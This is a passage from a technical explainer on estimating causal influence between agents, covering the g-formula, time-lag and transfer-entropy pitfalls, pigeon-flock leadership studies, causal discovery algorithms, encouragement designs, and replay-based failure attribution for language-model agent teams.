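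When faster measurement is impossible, a *cyclic causal model* can keep the feedback loop between the agents. Its equations describe the state the agents reach after they have finished responding to each other. This assumes that the noise stays constant while the agents settle, that they settle before the next measurement, and that there is exactly one state they can settle into, with or without an intervention.

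The equations can have a solution even when these assumptions fail. If β = γ = 1.5, the solution to the two trading equations implies that a bonus of 1 would lower A's purchases by 0.8, but traders who took turns following these rules would buy more and more without limit.

A cyclic model alone doesn't remove simultaneity bias. If the two noise variances can differ, the trading model has four unknowns (β, γ and the variances), but the data provide only three numbers, the variances of a and b and their covariance. The analyst still needs an outside push or some further assumption.

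### When the source reacts to the target

Over a longer run, a source's early action may change the target's state and so affect what the source does next. Suppose A wants B to accept a proposal. A tosses a coin to decide whether to send a first message. B then either leans towards accepting or remains doubtful, and A usually sends a follow-up only if B is doubtful. The table describes 2,000 runs.

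| First message | B's state afterwards | Runs | Runs with a follow-up | B accepts without follow-up | B accepts with follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaning towards | 800 | 80 | 60% | 80% |
| Yes | Doubtful | 200 | 180 | 20% | 40% |
| No | Leaning towards | 200 | 20 | 60% | 80% |
| No | Doubtful | 800 | 720 | 20% | 40% |

An analyst wants to know the effect of sending both messages instead of neither. B accepted in 52% of the runs with both messages and 48% of the runs with neither. A mostly sent follow-ups when B was hard to persuade, so B's state confounds the comparison, and the small difference doesn't show that persuasion hardly works.

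Comparing only runs in which B was in the same state removes the confounding, but it also leaves out the effect of the first message, which worked by changing B's state. In either state, acceptance is 20 percentage points higher with both messages than with neither, which is the correct effect of the follow-up alone. Without adjusting for B's state, the comparison is confounded. Epidemiologists call this situation *treatment-confounder feedback*.

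The epidemiologist James Robins published a solution in 1986, the *g-formula*. For two actions a₁ and a₂ and an outcome Y, it is

P(Y | do(a₁, a₂)) = Σ P(l | a₁) P(Y | a₁, l, a₂)

where the sum runs over the target's possible states l after the first action. In the example, the calculation goes as follows:

1. After a first message, B leans towards accepting in 80% of runs and is doubtful in 20%.
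2. With a follow-up, B accepts 80% of the time in the first state and 40% in the second.
3. Sending both messages would therefore lead to acceptance in 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72% of runs.
4. The same steps for sending neither give 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%.

The effect of both messages is 44 percentage points. The formula keeps B's natural response to the first message but discards A's habit of following up mainly with doubtful targets. It can also evaluate a rule for when A sends messages. If A always sent the first message and followed up only when B was doubtful, B would accept in 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of runs.

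The g-formula gives the right result only if the record includes everything that affects both A's decisions and B's answer, but the record can omit other causes of B's behaviour. Suppose a hidden good mood makes B more likely both to lean towards the proposal and to accept it. The g-formula remains correct as long as A reacts only to B's visible state. Comparing runs in which B's visible state is the same would now give a biased answer, because that state is a collider, a common effect of the first message and the mood.

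The data must also contain every relevant combination of actions and states. Only 20 of the 2,000 runs had a first message, a doubtful B and no follow-up. If A always followed up when B was doubtful, no run would show what happens when A stays silent. The number of combinations also grows quickly with time. Ten steps, each with two possible actions and two possible states, produce more than a million histories, so analysts have to model how the state develops, and errors in the model can accumulate from step to step.

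### Lags, windows and sampling

Delay can make one agent seem to influence another when it doesn't. Suppose a random signal of 0 or 1 reaches A after one step and B after two, and each agent copies it. B then always does what A did one step earlier, so A's past predicts B's next action perfectly. The transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit, the maximum when there are two options. But forcing A to act differently would not change what B does. In the same way, a trader with a faster news feed could seem to lead the market.

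An analyst who chooses the wrong lag can also miss a real influence. Suppose A acts at random and B copies what A did three steps earlier. Measuring A's effect on B one step ahead gives zero, even in an experiment that changes A's action, because the effect hasn't happened yet. Repeating behavior can also reverse the apparent direction of influence. If two agents repeat the same cycle every 10 steps and B follows A by 7 steps, B also does what A will do 3 steps later. Someone who checks only lags of up to 5 steps would conclude that B leads.

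Other effects start at once but build up slowly. Suppose B's position at each step is 0.9 times its previous position plus 0.1 times A's previous action. If both start at 0 and A's action then switches to 1 and stays there, B's position reaches 0.1 after one step and about 0.65 after ten, and it approaches 1 in the long run. A one-step measure therefore captures a tenth of the long-run effect.

Garland, Berdahl and colleagues (2018) point out in *Anatomy of Leadership in Collective Behaviour* that if the time lag used to measure influence is much longer than a typical response, every individual will seem to have a similar, random influence. They also argue that the right timescale depends on the question. Among migrating caribou, for example, older and more experienced animals may guide the whole migration, while pregnant or nursing females lead the herd towards better food along the way.

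The length of the window, the stretch of data used for each estimate, also matters. With ten independent observations, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. If an analyst tried 21 lags on unrelated agents and the tests were independent, the strongest correlation would pass that threshold about two thirds of the time. But a long window can average over changes in who is influencing whom. *Dynamical coupling during collective animal motion* (Richardson, Perony and colleagues, 2013) used sliding windows to study pairs of foraging meerkats. It found that within a single bout of foraging, first one animal's movements predicted the other's, and then the reverse.

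Recording actions too rarely can hide an influence or its direction. If A chooses each action at random and B copies A's previous action, a log of every second step shows no relationship between them. If A instead repeats its last action 90% of the time, the same log shows a clear relationship. But B's action matches A's current and previous recorded actions equally often, so the timing doesn't show who follows whom.

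Two-way influence can also look one-way at some lags. Del Tatto, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems*, simulated two variables that affected each other through a symmetric energy landscape. When both faced the same friction, transfer entropy was equal in the two directions. When one moved more slowly, transfer entropy was clearly higher from the slow variable to the fast one, because the slow variable's present state still predicted the future well, whereas the fast one had already adjusted. This asymmetry need not be an error, since such asymmetries did predict the effects of interventions where Del Tatto and colleagues observed every variable. But a result at one lag doesn't show that the fast variable never affects the slow one.

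### Leadership in pigeon flocks

Flocks of birds are a good test of how far time order can reveal influence, because researchers can record every animal's path. Nagy, Ákos and colleagues (2010), in *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks*, fitted GPS devices to homing pigeons that flew in flocks of up to ten. For each pair of birds, they compared the directions of flight at different time shifts:

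C_ij(τ) = average over t of v_i(t) · v_j(t + τ)

Here v_i(t) is an arrow of length 1 pointing in bird i's direction at time t. The product of two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point opposite ways. The *directional correlation delay* is the time shift τ that makes the average product largest. If this delay is positive, bird j tends to take up bird i's direction afterwards, and Nagy and colleagues counted i as the leader.

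About 63% of the comparisons between two birds had a clear leader, and the average delay was 0.37 seconds (standard deviation 0.27). Only 3 of the 15 flights contained a loop, such as A leading B, B leading C and C leading A. Nagy and colleagues concluded that the flocks had a hierarchy and that higher-ranking birds had more influence on the direction of flight.

The delays are short compared with the resolution of the data. The devices recorded a position every 0.2 seconds, and the smoothing filter had a width of 0.4 seconds. But smoothing both birds' paths equally doesn't make either bird seem earlier, and each delay is an average over many moments. GPS also measures direction better than position. Pettit, Perna and colleagues (2013), in *Interaction rules underlying group decisions in homing pigeons*, fixed two trackers to a pole and carried it along a straight track by bicycle. The error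 in the trackers' relative position was typically 1.7 metres, but the error that produced differences in their measured direction was about 5 centimetres.

A delay between two birds' turns doesn't show that the later bird turned because of the earlier one. A homing pigeon flying at a typical 55 kilometres per hour covers 5.7 metres in 0.37 seconds. If one bird flew 5.7 metres behind another along the same curved path, it would turn 0.37 seconds later even if it ignored the bird in front. The first bird to reach each bend would be counted as leading all the others, the second as leading all but the first, and so on, which would produce a hierarchy without loops. The scarcity of loops therefore doesn't show that the birds were copying one another.

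Perna, Grégoire and Mann (2014), in *On the duality between interaction responses and mutual positions*, used simulated animals to show that directional delay can suggest leadership where there is no influence. Each animal kept to its own place along a common path, with random deviations, and never responded to the others. Judged by directional delay, an animal in front of another appeared to lead it, while neither appeared to lead when the two moved side by side.

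Perna and colleagues leave open the possibility that real flocks have leaders. The path in their simulation existed in advance, but a real flock may create its path as it moves. In that case the animal in front chooses the direction first, and the researchers consider it reasonable to credit that animal with the decision. The delay alone can't show whether a flock is following an existing path or creating one.

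Position and delay are closely linked in real animals. Nagy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between a bird's rank and how far forward it flew. Schaerf, Herbert-Read and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying differences in the rules of interaction between individuals*, filmed 40 pairs of mosquitofish and calculated the delay when each fish was in front. The fish in front was the leader by this measure in 73 of 80 cases. In both species, the delay may therefore add little to what one could guess about influence from who is ahead.

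The first agent to move is also not necessarily the one that decides what the group does. *Inferring influence and leadership in moving animal groups* (Strandburg-Peshkin, Papageorgiou et al., 2018) also defines influence causally, and describes turning first as only a proxy for it. The paper gives the example of a troop of olive baboons that departed only when one old female set off. Other baboons could move first, but the troop stayed until she chose to follow. A ranking by time order would credit whichever baboon moved first.

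The results also depend on the length of the time window. Sridhar, Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring social influence in animal groups across multiple timescales*, applied the delay method to pigeons and golden shiner fish with windows of 7, 15, 30 and 60 seconds. They tried to predict which animals the method would identify as leaders, in samples where guessing would be right half the time. For pigeons, the birds' relative positions were the better predictor with the shortest window (54% accuracy, compared with 51% for speed and acceleration), but speed and acceleration were better with the longest (66% compared with 64%). Longer windows also made influence look more unequal in both species, with a few individuals having far more than the rest.

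The delay between two animals may vary within a single recording. *Identifying influential neighbors in animal flocking* reports that applying Nagy and colleagues' method to different parts of one experiment gave substantially different delays for the same pair of fish. Averaging over a whole recording can therefore make a changing relationship look fixed.

Replacing the delay with transfer entropy may identify leaders more accurately. *An information-theoretic approach to infer the underlying interaction domain among elements* (2020) cites a zebrafish simulation in which transfer entropy did better than cross-correlation. But it doesn't solve the problem of a shared path. In *Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish*, Crosato, Jiang and colleagues (2017) analysed 455 U-turns by groups of five fish and found that transfer entropy was highest at a lag of 0.12 seconds.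 They stress that transfer entropy measures prediction, which may reflect a common cause and cannot establish a causal effect.

Researchers do not always distinguish information about another agent's behaviour from causal influence on it. *Naïve individuals promote collective exploration in homing pigeons* reports that, in pairs up to 30 metres apart, the bird ahead gave more information about the path of the bird behind than the bird behind gave about the path of the bird ahead. The article treats the distance between the birds as a moment-to-moment measure of causal influence. Two birds on a common path could produce the same pattern without either responding to the other.

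Researchers still use delays as evidence of influence. In *Bounded entropy production constrains hierarchical decision-making in homing pigeon flocks*, Ghosh, Rai and colleagues (2026) simulated birds that correct their course when they stray too far from the direction of home. Each correction can prompt the other birds to correct theirs, but the lower the first bird's rank, the less likely this is. The simulation matched real flocks of two, four and eight pigeons only when the hierarchy was weaker in larger flocks. Ghosh and colleagues then fitted a related formula to the delays in the real flights and found the same trend.

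The birds' average delays stayed within about 0.25 seconds, close to pigeons' reaction times in other studies. This is consistent with the birds responding to each other, but it also corresponds to a gap of about 4 metres at 55 kilometres per hour. Both analyses use recorded flights in which nobody altered any bird's behaviour. Their agreement supports the model's description of the timing but doesn't show that the early turns caused the later ones.

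### Changing what the leader knows

Stronger evidence comes from comparing how a bird flies in company with how it flies alone. Pettit and colleagues released each pigeon alone 21 times, until it had learned its own route home, and then released the birds in pairs. They analysed 80 paired flights to see whose solo route each pair moved towards. If birds A and B follow A's route instead of B's, B is flying somewhere it would probably not have gone alone. This is much closer to a test of influence than a delay is, because B's solo flights indicate what it would have done without A.

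The results partly support using position as a sign of leadership. A bird that got in front tended to set the direction. Birds that had flown faster when alone tended to fly slightly ahead of their partners and to dominate the choice of route. A bird can therefore lead because it is faster, without its partner recognising it as a leader.

Other experiments changed what the birds knew. In *Lack of experience-based stratification in homing pigeon leadership hierarchies*, Watts, Pettit and colleagues (2016) familiarised half of each flock with a release site, then reversed the birds' roles at a second site. According to the summary published with their data, experienced birds held the top position significantly more often than inexperienced ones, but the other experienced birds did not consistently rank in the top half. Knowledge therefore affected which bird ranked first by the delay measure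 but did not determine the whole ranking. Schaerf and colleagues gave one fish in each of 20 pairs an extra five minutes to explore the tank. That fish was in front more often than its partner in only 9 pairs, about as many as would be expected by chance.

*Misinformed leaders lose influence over pigeon flocks* (Watts et al., 2016) reports the most direct test of a leader's control over a flock. The researchers used clock-shifting, which gives a pigeon a form of jet lag that disturbs its sense of direction. According to the University of Oxford's *Pigeon flock members can ‘overrule’ incompetent leaders, research shows* (2016), they worked with eight flocks of five birds and clock-shifted only the established leader, the whole flock or no birds. Flocks tended to stray from their usual path when every bird was clock-shifted, but generally stayed on course when only the leader was.

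Most of the misinformed leaders lost their place, spending less time at the front and less time being followed. If the top bird had simply steered the others, its error should have spread through the flock. The ranking from ordinary flights therefore failed to predict what would happen when the leader was wrong. The leaders may still have had some influence. The other birds may have noticed the error and taken over, or the leader may have become unsure and paid more attention to them. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed the leader's information but didn't control its movements.

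Researchers can use robots to control how some members of a group move. In an experiment described in *Social Integrating Robots Suggest Mitigation Strategies for Ecosystem Decay*, three robots swam steadily in one direction among three zebrafish. The fish tended to swim the same way, whereas fish without robots had no preferred direction. The robots kept their direction whatever the fish did, so the fish could not influence them, and the experimenters had chosen that direction, which ruled out a common cause. The result shows the joint influence of three robots, not how much influence a single real fish would have. *An open-source closed-loop Virtual Reality system to investigate social interactions* presents a system in which a real fish swims with a virtual one, so researchers can vary the virtual fish's behaviour and measure the real fish's response.

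### Causal discovery from time series

When nobody can intervene, *causal discovery* algorithms try to infer from recorded data which agents affect which others, and at what lags. Del Tatto and colleagues explain that transfer entropy amounts to a single test for each pair, holding the target's own past fixed. The more general algorithms run many such tests, holding different sets of variables fixed.

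A widely used example is PCMCI, which the climate researcher Jakob Runge and colleagues developed. It works in two stages:

1. For each agent's current action, the algorithm starts with all the agents' past actions up to a maximum lag. It discards those that give no further information once it accounts for some of the others. The remaining ones are the likely direct causes.
2. It then tests each possible link from a past action of one agent to a current action of another, while holding fixed the likely causes of both actions. Including the causes of the earlier action reduces the false links that strong habits would otherwise create.

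Suppose a signal reaches A after one step and B after two, as before, but each agent sometimes copies it incorrectly. If the record includes the signal, PCMCI can find that A's past doesn't help predict B once the signal is known, and correctly draw no link from A to B. This fails if A copies the signal perfectly, because A's action and the signal then contain the same information, and no test on the record can distinguish which of them B follows.

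The method relies on four main assumptions, and groups of agents can violate all of them. The record must include every common cause, but agents may act on the same private news. Each effect must take at least one recorded time step, which fails if agents react between log entries. The relationships must stay the same throughout, but agents can learn and leaders can change. The tests must also be able to detect every influence. If A and B each toss a coin and C acts only when the results differ, C's action is unrelated to either toss alone, so the first stage would discard both causes.

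Later versions relax some of these assumptions. PCMCI+ allows effects within a single recorded step but not loops within that step, so it still cannot represent two agents that respond to each other between measurements. LPCMCI, by Andreas Gerhardus and Runge, allows hidden common causes. If it is given only A's and B's actions in the example with the delayed signal, its correct output is a link with an undecided mark, meaning that A may affect B or that something hidden may affect both.

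A third agent can sometimes help show whether A influences B or the two are related only through a hidden common cause. Suppose C acts before A, and C's actions help predict B's, but stop helping once A's action is known. If A and B were related only through a hidden common cause, C's influence on A would not make C's actions predict B's. The pattern is therefore evidence that A influences B. This reasoning is similar to using the random bonus as an outside push, and it requires tests accurate enough to distinguish a weak relationship from none.

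Influence is hard to measure accurately when there are many agents and long delays. Ten agents have 90 ordered pairs, so checking five lags for each pair requires 450 tests. If no agent influenced any other, tests at the 5% level would still produce about 22 false links. A stricter threshold would remove most of them but also miss more weak influences. Checking for slower effects requires more lags, and therefore more tests.

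Observing too few variables can produce a convincing but false direction of influence, even with plenty of data. Del Tatto and colleagues simulated three interacting variables and analysed only two of them. Transfer entropy between the two was mainly in one direction, but this did not reflect a causal relationship. They exposed the error by setting the supposed cause to different values and observing the other variable.

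## Estimating influence by experiment and by replay

Del Tatto and colleagues could detect a false direction of influence because they could set one variable and observe the other. The same approach works with agents. If a coin toss decides what agent A does, A's action can't depend on news that both agents read, traits they share or what B did earlier. If B's behaviour then differs between heads and tails by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from A.

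### Randomising the action or the exposure

An experimenter who controls A can randomise its behaviour. Before each run, a coin toss decides whether A posts a warning or stays silent, and the experimenter compares how often B sells in the two sets of runs. The difference estimates the average causal effect of the warning, including any effect that reaches B through other agents. When a run has many steps, a new toss at each step also removes the confounding that arises when A follows up mainly with doubtful targets.

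Another option is to let A post freely and randomise whether each post reaches B. Facebook hid some friends' stories at random, which gave Eckles and Bakshy a benchmark for observational methods. The design suits sources that nobody can control, such as people, but it measures a narrower effect. If B's other contacts repeat everything A writes, hiding A's posts from B may change nothing, even though A influences the whole group. The design also covers only posts that A chose to write.

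The best-known large experiment of this kind took place on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, randomly divided the adults who visited Facebook that day into three groups. About 60 million saw a reminder to vote, a button to report having voted, and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 saw the reminder and button without the pictures, and about 613,000 saw none of these.

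Bond and colleagues then checked public voting records for a subset of users. People who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw the reminder alone, so the faces caused the increase. The reminder alone had no detectable effect. Detecting an effect as small as 0.39 points requires a large sample. If about half of people vote, each group needs roughly 126,000 people for a 95% confidence interval around that difference to exclude zero.

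The experiment also measured influence between friends, because it assigned each friend's message at random. For every close friend who got the message with faces, a user became about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. Bond and colleagues estimated that most of the extra votes came through friends. That estimate adds up a tiny effect over a vast number of friendships, so a small error in the per-friend effect would change the total greatly.

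### Encouraging the source

An experimenter can often nudge a source but not control it. A language model prompted to influence another agent may decline to try, and an unprompted model may try anyway. In an *encouragement design*, the experimenter randomly chooses which sources to nudge and records whether each source acts as encouraged. *Inter-Agent Influence* uses this design with language models. Besides the effect of assigning the prompt, described earlier, it estimates two quantities that depend on whether the source tried. The effect given an attempt compares prompted runs in which the source tried to influence the target with unprompted runs in which it did not. The *complier effect* is the effect of an attempt in runs where the source would try only if prompted.

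An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose half of all targets are receptive and agree to a request 30% of the time when nobody tries to influence them, while the rest agree 10% of the time. An attempt raises either rate by 20 percentage points. A source with the prompt tries to influence every receptive target and a fifth of the others, while a source without the prompt never tries.

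| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of assigning the prompt | 32% − 20% | 12 points |
| Effect given an attempt | 46.7% − 20% | 26.7 points |
| Complier effect | 12 points / 0.6 | 20 points |

The prompt's effect is only 12 points because 40% of prompted sources never try. Comparing runs by whether the source made an attempt gives 26.7 points, which overstates the effect of an attempt because five in six attempts went to receptive targets. Random assignment made the prompted and unprompted runs alike, but selecting runs by what the source did afterwards made them differ again. The selection rules in *Inter-Agent Influence* kept between 20% and 58% of prompted runs, depending on the kind of influence, and 91% of unprompted ones.

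The complier effect avoids this selection by using every run. It treats the prompt as an instrumental variable, like the random bonus in the trading example:

complier effect = effect of the prompt on the outcome / effect of the prompt on the rate of attempts

Besides random assignment, this formula requires that no source would try without the prompt but hold back with it (*monotonicity*), and that the prompt affects the target only by causing attempts (*exclusion*). Exclusion partly failed in *Inter-Agent Influence*. Prompted runs continued after the target said no, whereas unprompted runs ended at its first decision, so the prompt also gave the target more chances to say yes. Even prompted runs with no recorded attempt ended in approval more often than unprompted ones. The formula attributes all of these extra approvals to the attempts, and a few of the resulting estimates were above 100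 percentage points, which is impossible.

Overall, the prompt made target agents more likely to decide as the source wanted. Random assignment by itself identifies only the effect of assigning the prompt, and that effect, too, includes the extra chances.

### When treating one agent changes others

When many agents are connected, an experiment can also understate the effect of treating everyone, because treating one agent affects its contacts. Suppose agents sell 10% of the time if nobody receives a warning. A warning adds 20 points to the recipient's own rate, and having warned contacts adds up to 20 more, in proportion to the share of contacts warned. If a coin toss decides who is warned, about half of each agent's contacts are. Warned agents then sell about 40% of the time and unwarned agents about 20%, a difference of 20 points. But warning everybody instead of nobody would raise the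 rate from 10% to 50%, an increase of 40 points, which is twice the difference measured in the experiment.

This is *interference*, in which treating one agent changes another's outcome. Here it hides half the effect because the comparison group received part of the treatment indirectly. Interference can also exaggerate an effect, as when agents compete for the same customers and a treatment that helps some of them takes sales from the rest. In the voting experiment, nearly everyone who saw no message had friends who did, so 0.39 points is the effect of showing the message to one more person, not the effect of running the campaign instead of cancelling it.

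*Cluster designs* reduce the problem by assigning whole groups of connected agents to the same treatment. If 90% of each agent's contacts are in its own group, warned agents in the example sell 49% of the time and unwarned agents 11%, a difference of 38 points. The estimate is less precise, however, because a thousand agents in twenty groups provide only twenty separate assignments.

To measure influence, though, an analyst has to estimate the spillover itself. An *exposure mapping* is a rule that reduces the pattern of treatments to what matters for one agent, such as whether it got a warning and whether any of its contacts did. The analyst can then compare unwarned agents that had a warned contact with unwarned agents that had none. The two groups are not directly comparable, because agents with more contacts are more likely to have a warned one. If each agent has a 10% chance of a warning,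 an agent with one contact has a 10% chance of having a warned contact, and an agent with ten contacts has a 65% chance. The usual remedy is to weight each agent by the inverse of its probability of receiving the exposure it got, which the experimenter knows from the design.

Rare exposures leave little data. With independent coin tosses, an agent's ten contacts all receive the warning only once in 1,024 assignments. If all ten belong to one cluster assigned by a single toss, they all receive it half the time. The estimates also depend on the accuracy of the mapping. If warnings travel through two contacts and the mapping allows for one, some agents in the comparison group have heard the news.

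When the agents are software, a simpler solution is to run separate copies of the whole system and treat each run as one unit.

### Rewinding a run

With software, an experimenter can also return to a single moment and change one thing. To measure how A's message affected what B eventually did:

1. Restore the system to the moment just before A's message, including the environment, every agent's context and memory, and any pending tasks.
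2. Replace A's message with another one and leave everything else as it was.
3. Let all the agents continue under their usual policies until the outcome is known, and repeat this many times with fresh random draws.
4. Do the same with A's original message in place.
5. Compare the two distributions of outcomes.

Suppose B sells in 35 of 100 reruns with A's original message and 20 of 100 with the replacement. The estimated effect is 15 percentage points. Its standard error is

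√(0.35 × 0.65/100 + 0.20 × 0.80/100) ≈ 0.062

so the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 27 points. The message probably made a sale more likely, but the effect could be trivial or large. With 10 reruns of each kind and the same rates, the interval would run from −24 to 54. With 400, it would run from 9 to 21.

Step 4, a *same-input rerun*, controls for randomness. B sells 35% of the time after A's original message and 20% of the time after the replacement, a difference of 15 points. If B sold in the original run, comparing that single outcome with the 20% would give a difference of 80 points, most of it due to chance.

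*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds this control into a test of how well language models diagnose other agents' failures. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The original agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from its original action, and the score is the difference in success rates. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over 62 failures. The control mattered little here because the test kept only failures from which the agent rarely recovered by itself (3.5% of the time on average). It would matter much more for a run that failed by bad luck.

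All the reruns in the example start from one moment in one run. Another thousand reruns would give a precise estimate for that moment but no information about A's influence at other moments or in other runs. Estimating how much A usually sways B requires starting points from many runs, and the uncertainty then depends on both the number of starting points and the number of reruns from each.

Like counterfactual influence, replay compares the probabilities of B's actions. It doesn't determine what B would have done on a particular occasion given the same random draws. Reusing the random seed doesn't solve this problem for language models, because once the two conversations differ, the same random number can pick unrelated words.

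### Checking the restored state

An incomplete restoration can go unnoticed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tools sometimes fail at random, then continued five copies of each with a fixed script instead of a language model. The copies of each snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the stream of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that too, every copy matched the original run.

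Comparing copies with each other would therefore have missed the error, as would comparing final results, which were the same in every case. The right check is to continue from the restored state without changing anything and compare that run with the original. An incomplete restoration doesn't necessarily spoil a comparison between two messages if both continue from the same restored state, but the result may describe a slightly different situation from the one recorded.

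In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps that agents operate by writing programs. Only 42 reruns matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were in printed text about when a login would expire. When printed text was ignored, 66 reruns matched without the reset and 70 with it. Such text doesn't affect a fixed program, but a language model reads it and might act on it.

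Two reconstructed states can match on every check and still respond differently to a new input. Liu and Lu had two reconstructions with the same output, database contents and test result. They sent both the same password-reset request and got the same reply, but the databases differed afterwards because the random number generators had reached different positions.

According to *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), rerunning from a record is guaranteed to give an unbiased answer if everything that affects the rest of the run is either in the record or random in a known way, so that the experimenter can sample it again. If agents read only one another's recorded messages and fixed instructions, the record is complete. If an agent consults a live website, something outside the record may have changed, and the guarantee no longer holds.

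*Causal Agent Replay* points out that models on shared servers can give different answers to identical input even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness, because the arithmetic depends on which requests the server processes together. Exact repetition may then be impossible, so the check has to compare distributions.

### Deleting, blanking and resampling

The measured influence depends heavily on what replaces A's message. Deleting A removes its messages and may also change who speaks next. Blanking keeps A's turn but empties the message. Resampling draws another message from A's policy in the same situation.

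Deletion and blanking can put the other agents in situations they would never normally face. Chen and colleagues prove a lower limit on this shift for teams in which later agents read A's message word for word. The distance between what a later agent sees with A present and what it sees with A ablated is at least

1 − (probability that A would send a blank message)

on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. If A sends a blank message 2% of the time, the distance is at least 0.98. The resulting bias in the value of A's message depends on how strongly the later agents react to the strange input, and it can be zero if they ignore it. More reruns do not reduce it.

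Blanking an agent's message and resampling it can rank agents differently. Suppose a planner's message leads to success 65% of the time, compared with 60% for other messages it might have written. If the message is blank, the next agent finds no plan and gives up, so success falls to 10%. The planner's measured influence is therefore 55 percentage points by blanking and 5 by resampling. An editor speaks next, and its message raises success to 75%, compared with 65% for its usual messages and 60% for a blank one. The editor's influence is 15 points by blanking and 10 by resampling, so it ranks below the planner by blanking but above it by resampling.

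Both rankings are valid because they answer different questions. Anyone planning to remove the planner needs to know that the system will collapse without it. Finding out which message was unusually good requires comparing each message with what the same agent would otherwise have written. Chen and colleagues use resampling because they want to train agents to write better messages. But resampling, like counterfactual influence, gives a score of zero if the planner always writes the same plan.

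Replacing a message can also change more than the experimenter intended, since an empty message differs from a real one in length and format as well as content. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) separate these effects by replaying recorded games under four conditions: the partner's real message, unrelated text presented as the partner's, the same unrelated text not attributed to the partner, and no message. Comparing the real message with unrelated text in the same format isolates the effect of content, while comparing the two versions of the unrelated text isolates the effect of believing that it came from the partner.

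A model's response to a claim can depend heavily on who appears to have written it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that moved identical wrong claims from a model's own reasoning to a message from a user or a tool. The model then explicitly corrected them 23 to 93 percentage points more often. A replay that puts A's words in the wrong place in B's prompt could therefore measure the effect of their apparent author instead of the words.

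Some substitutes are invalid because they describe an impossible situation. If A deleted a file and then reported the deletion, replacing the report with "nothing has changed" gives B a message that the missing file contradicts. Extreme substitutes, such as those in CAIR, are possible but unusual. CAIR's substitutes differ from the original output as much as possible, so they come closer to measuring A's potential influence than its usual influence.

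Replacing a whole message can also be too coarse. In *CAM*, Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026) study teams of agents that write software, in which one agent's output may cover the requirements, the design and the programming language. The researchers changed these parts separately and in combination. In 78.8% of cases, the choice of programming language affected the final program's correctness only when something else changed too, so testing one part at a time would have made it look irrelevant.

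### Sharing credit between steps

*Causal Agent Replay* resamples each step of a run in turn. It can also force a particular action, change what a tool returned, edit the history or switch to another model. Resampling is the basic test because it introduces only actions the agent could take on its own.

Replay can make an earlier step seem as responsible for a failure as the step that caused it. Suppose a run has three steps and fails if and only if the agent makes a bad choice at step 2, which happens 30% of the time. In the recorded run, it made that choice. Resampling step 2 lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%. Resampling step 1 does the same, because step 2 is then rerun too. Resampling step 3 changes nothing.

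The method picks the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, here step 2. This step is called the *point of commitment*, after which redoing a decision no longer prevents the failure. Rerunning from the same input leads to the same conclusion. The failure rate is 30% whether step 1 is kept or redone along with the later steps, so the choice at step 1 made no difference.

The latest such step can come after the one that introduced the error. If a checker at the end catches half of all errors but missed this one, resampling the checker would often make the run succeed. The rule would then pick the checker, although another agent introduced the error. The chosen step also depends on the number of reruns, because detecting a small effect at a late step may take many of them.

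The method estimates Shapley values to divide responsibility among steps that matter jointly. It holds some steps at their recorded actions, resamples the others and measures how often the run fails. These failure rates are the group outcomes in the Shapley calculation. The method averages over a random sample of the possible step orders and pairs each order with its reverse to reduce noise.

In a test with a known answer, a run failed only if two steps both went wrong. The reported total implies that each step went wrong 30% of the time. Resampling one step while holding the other fixed lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, so each step seems responsible for 70 points, or 140 together. But resampling both lowers the rate to 9%, a drop of 91 points. The Shapley value splits this drop equally, so the correct value for each step is 0.455. The method estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero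 for a third step that didn't affect the outcome.

This shows that the calculation works when the steps are simple and independent. Real conversations are harder because holding a later message fixed while resampling an earlier one can leave the later message answering a question that nobody asked. Such a run provides little information about either message. *Causal Agent Replay* tested its method on only two artificial systems, so it is unknown how often this problem distorts the results in practice.

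### Naming the step that caused a failure

Most work on failed runs has a language model read the log instead of rerunning the agents. The standard test is Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. For each run, a method must identify the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, and the agent that took that step.

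*Causal Agent Replay* reports that the best accuracy for naming the step was about 14% when the benchmark appeared in 2025. Scores have since risen considerably. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map how each step depends on earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also traces how errors spread, and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. The table compares their best results with those of a single prompt about the whole log.

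| Method | Model | Runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | GLM-5.2 | All 184 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | All 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 58 from a hand-built team | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 126 from automatically designed teams | 66.7% | 50.0% |

The best methods therefore still miss the exact step in nearly half of the runs. Long logs have been especially difficult. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that earlier methods' accuracy fell from about 15% on logs of 10 steps to almost zero on logs of about 100 steps.

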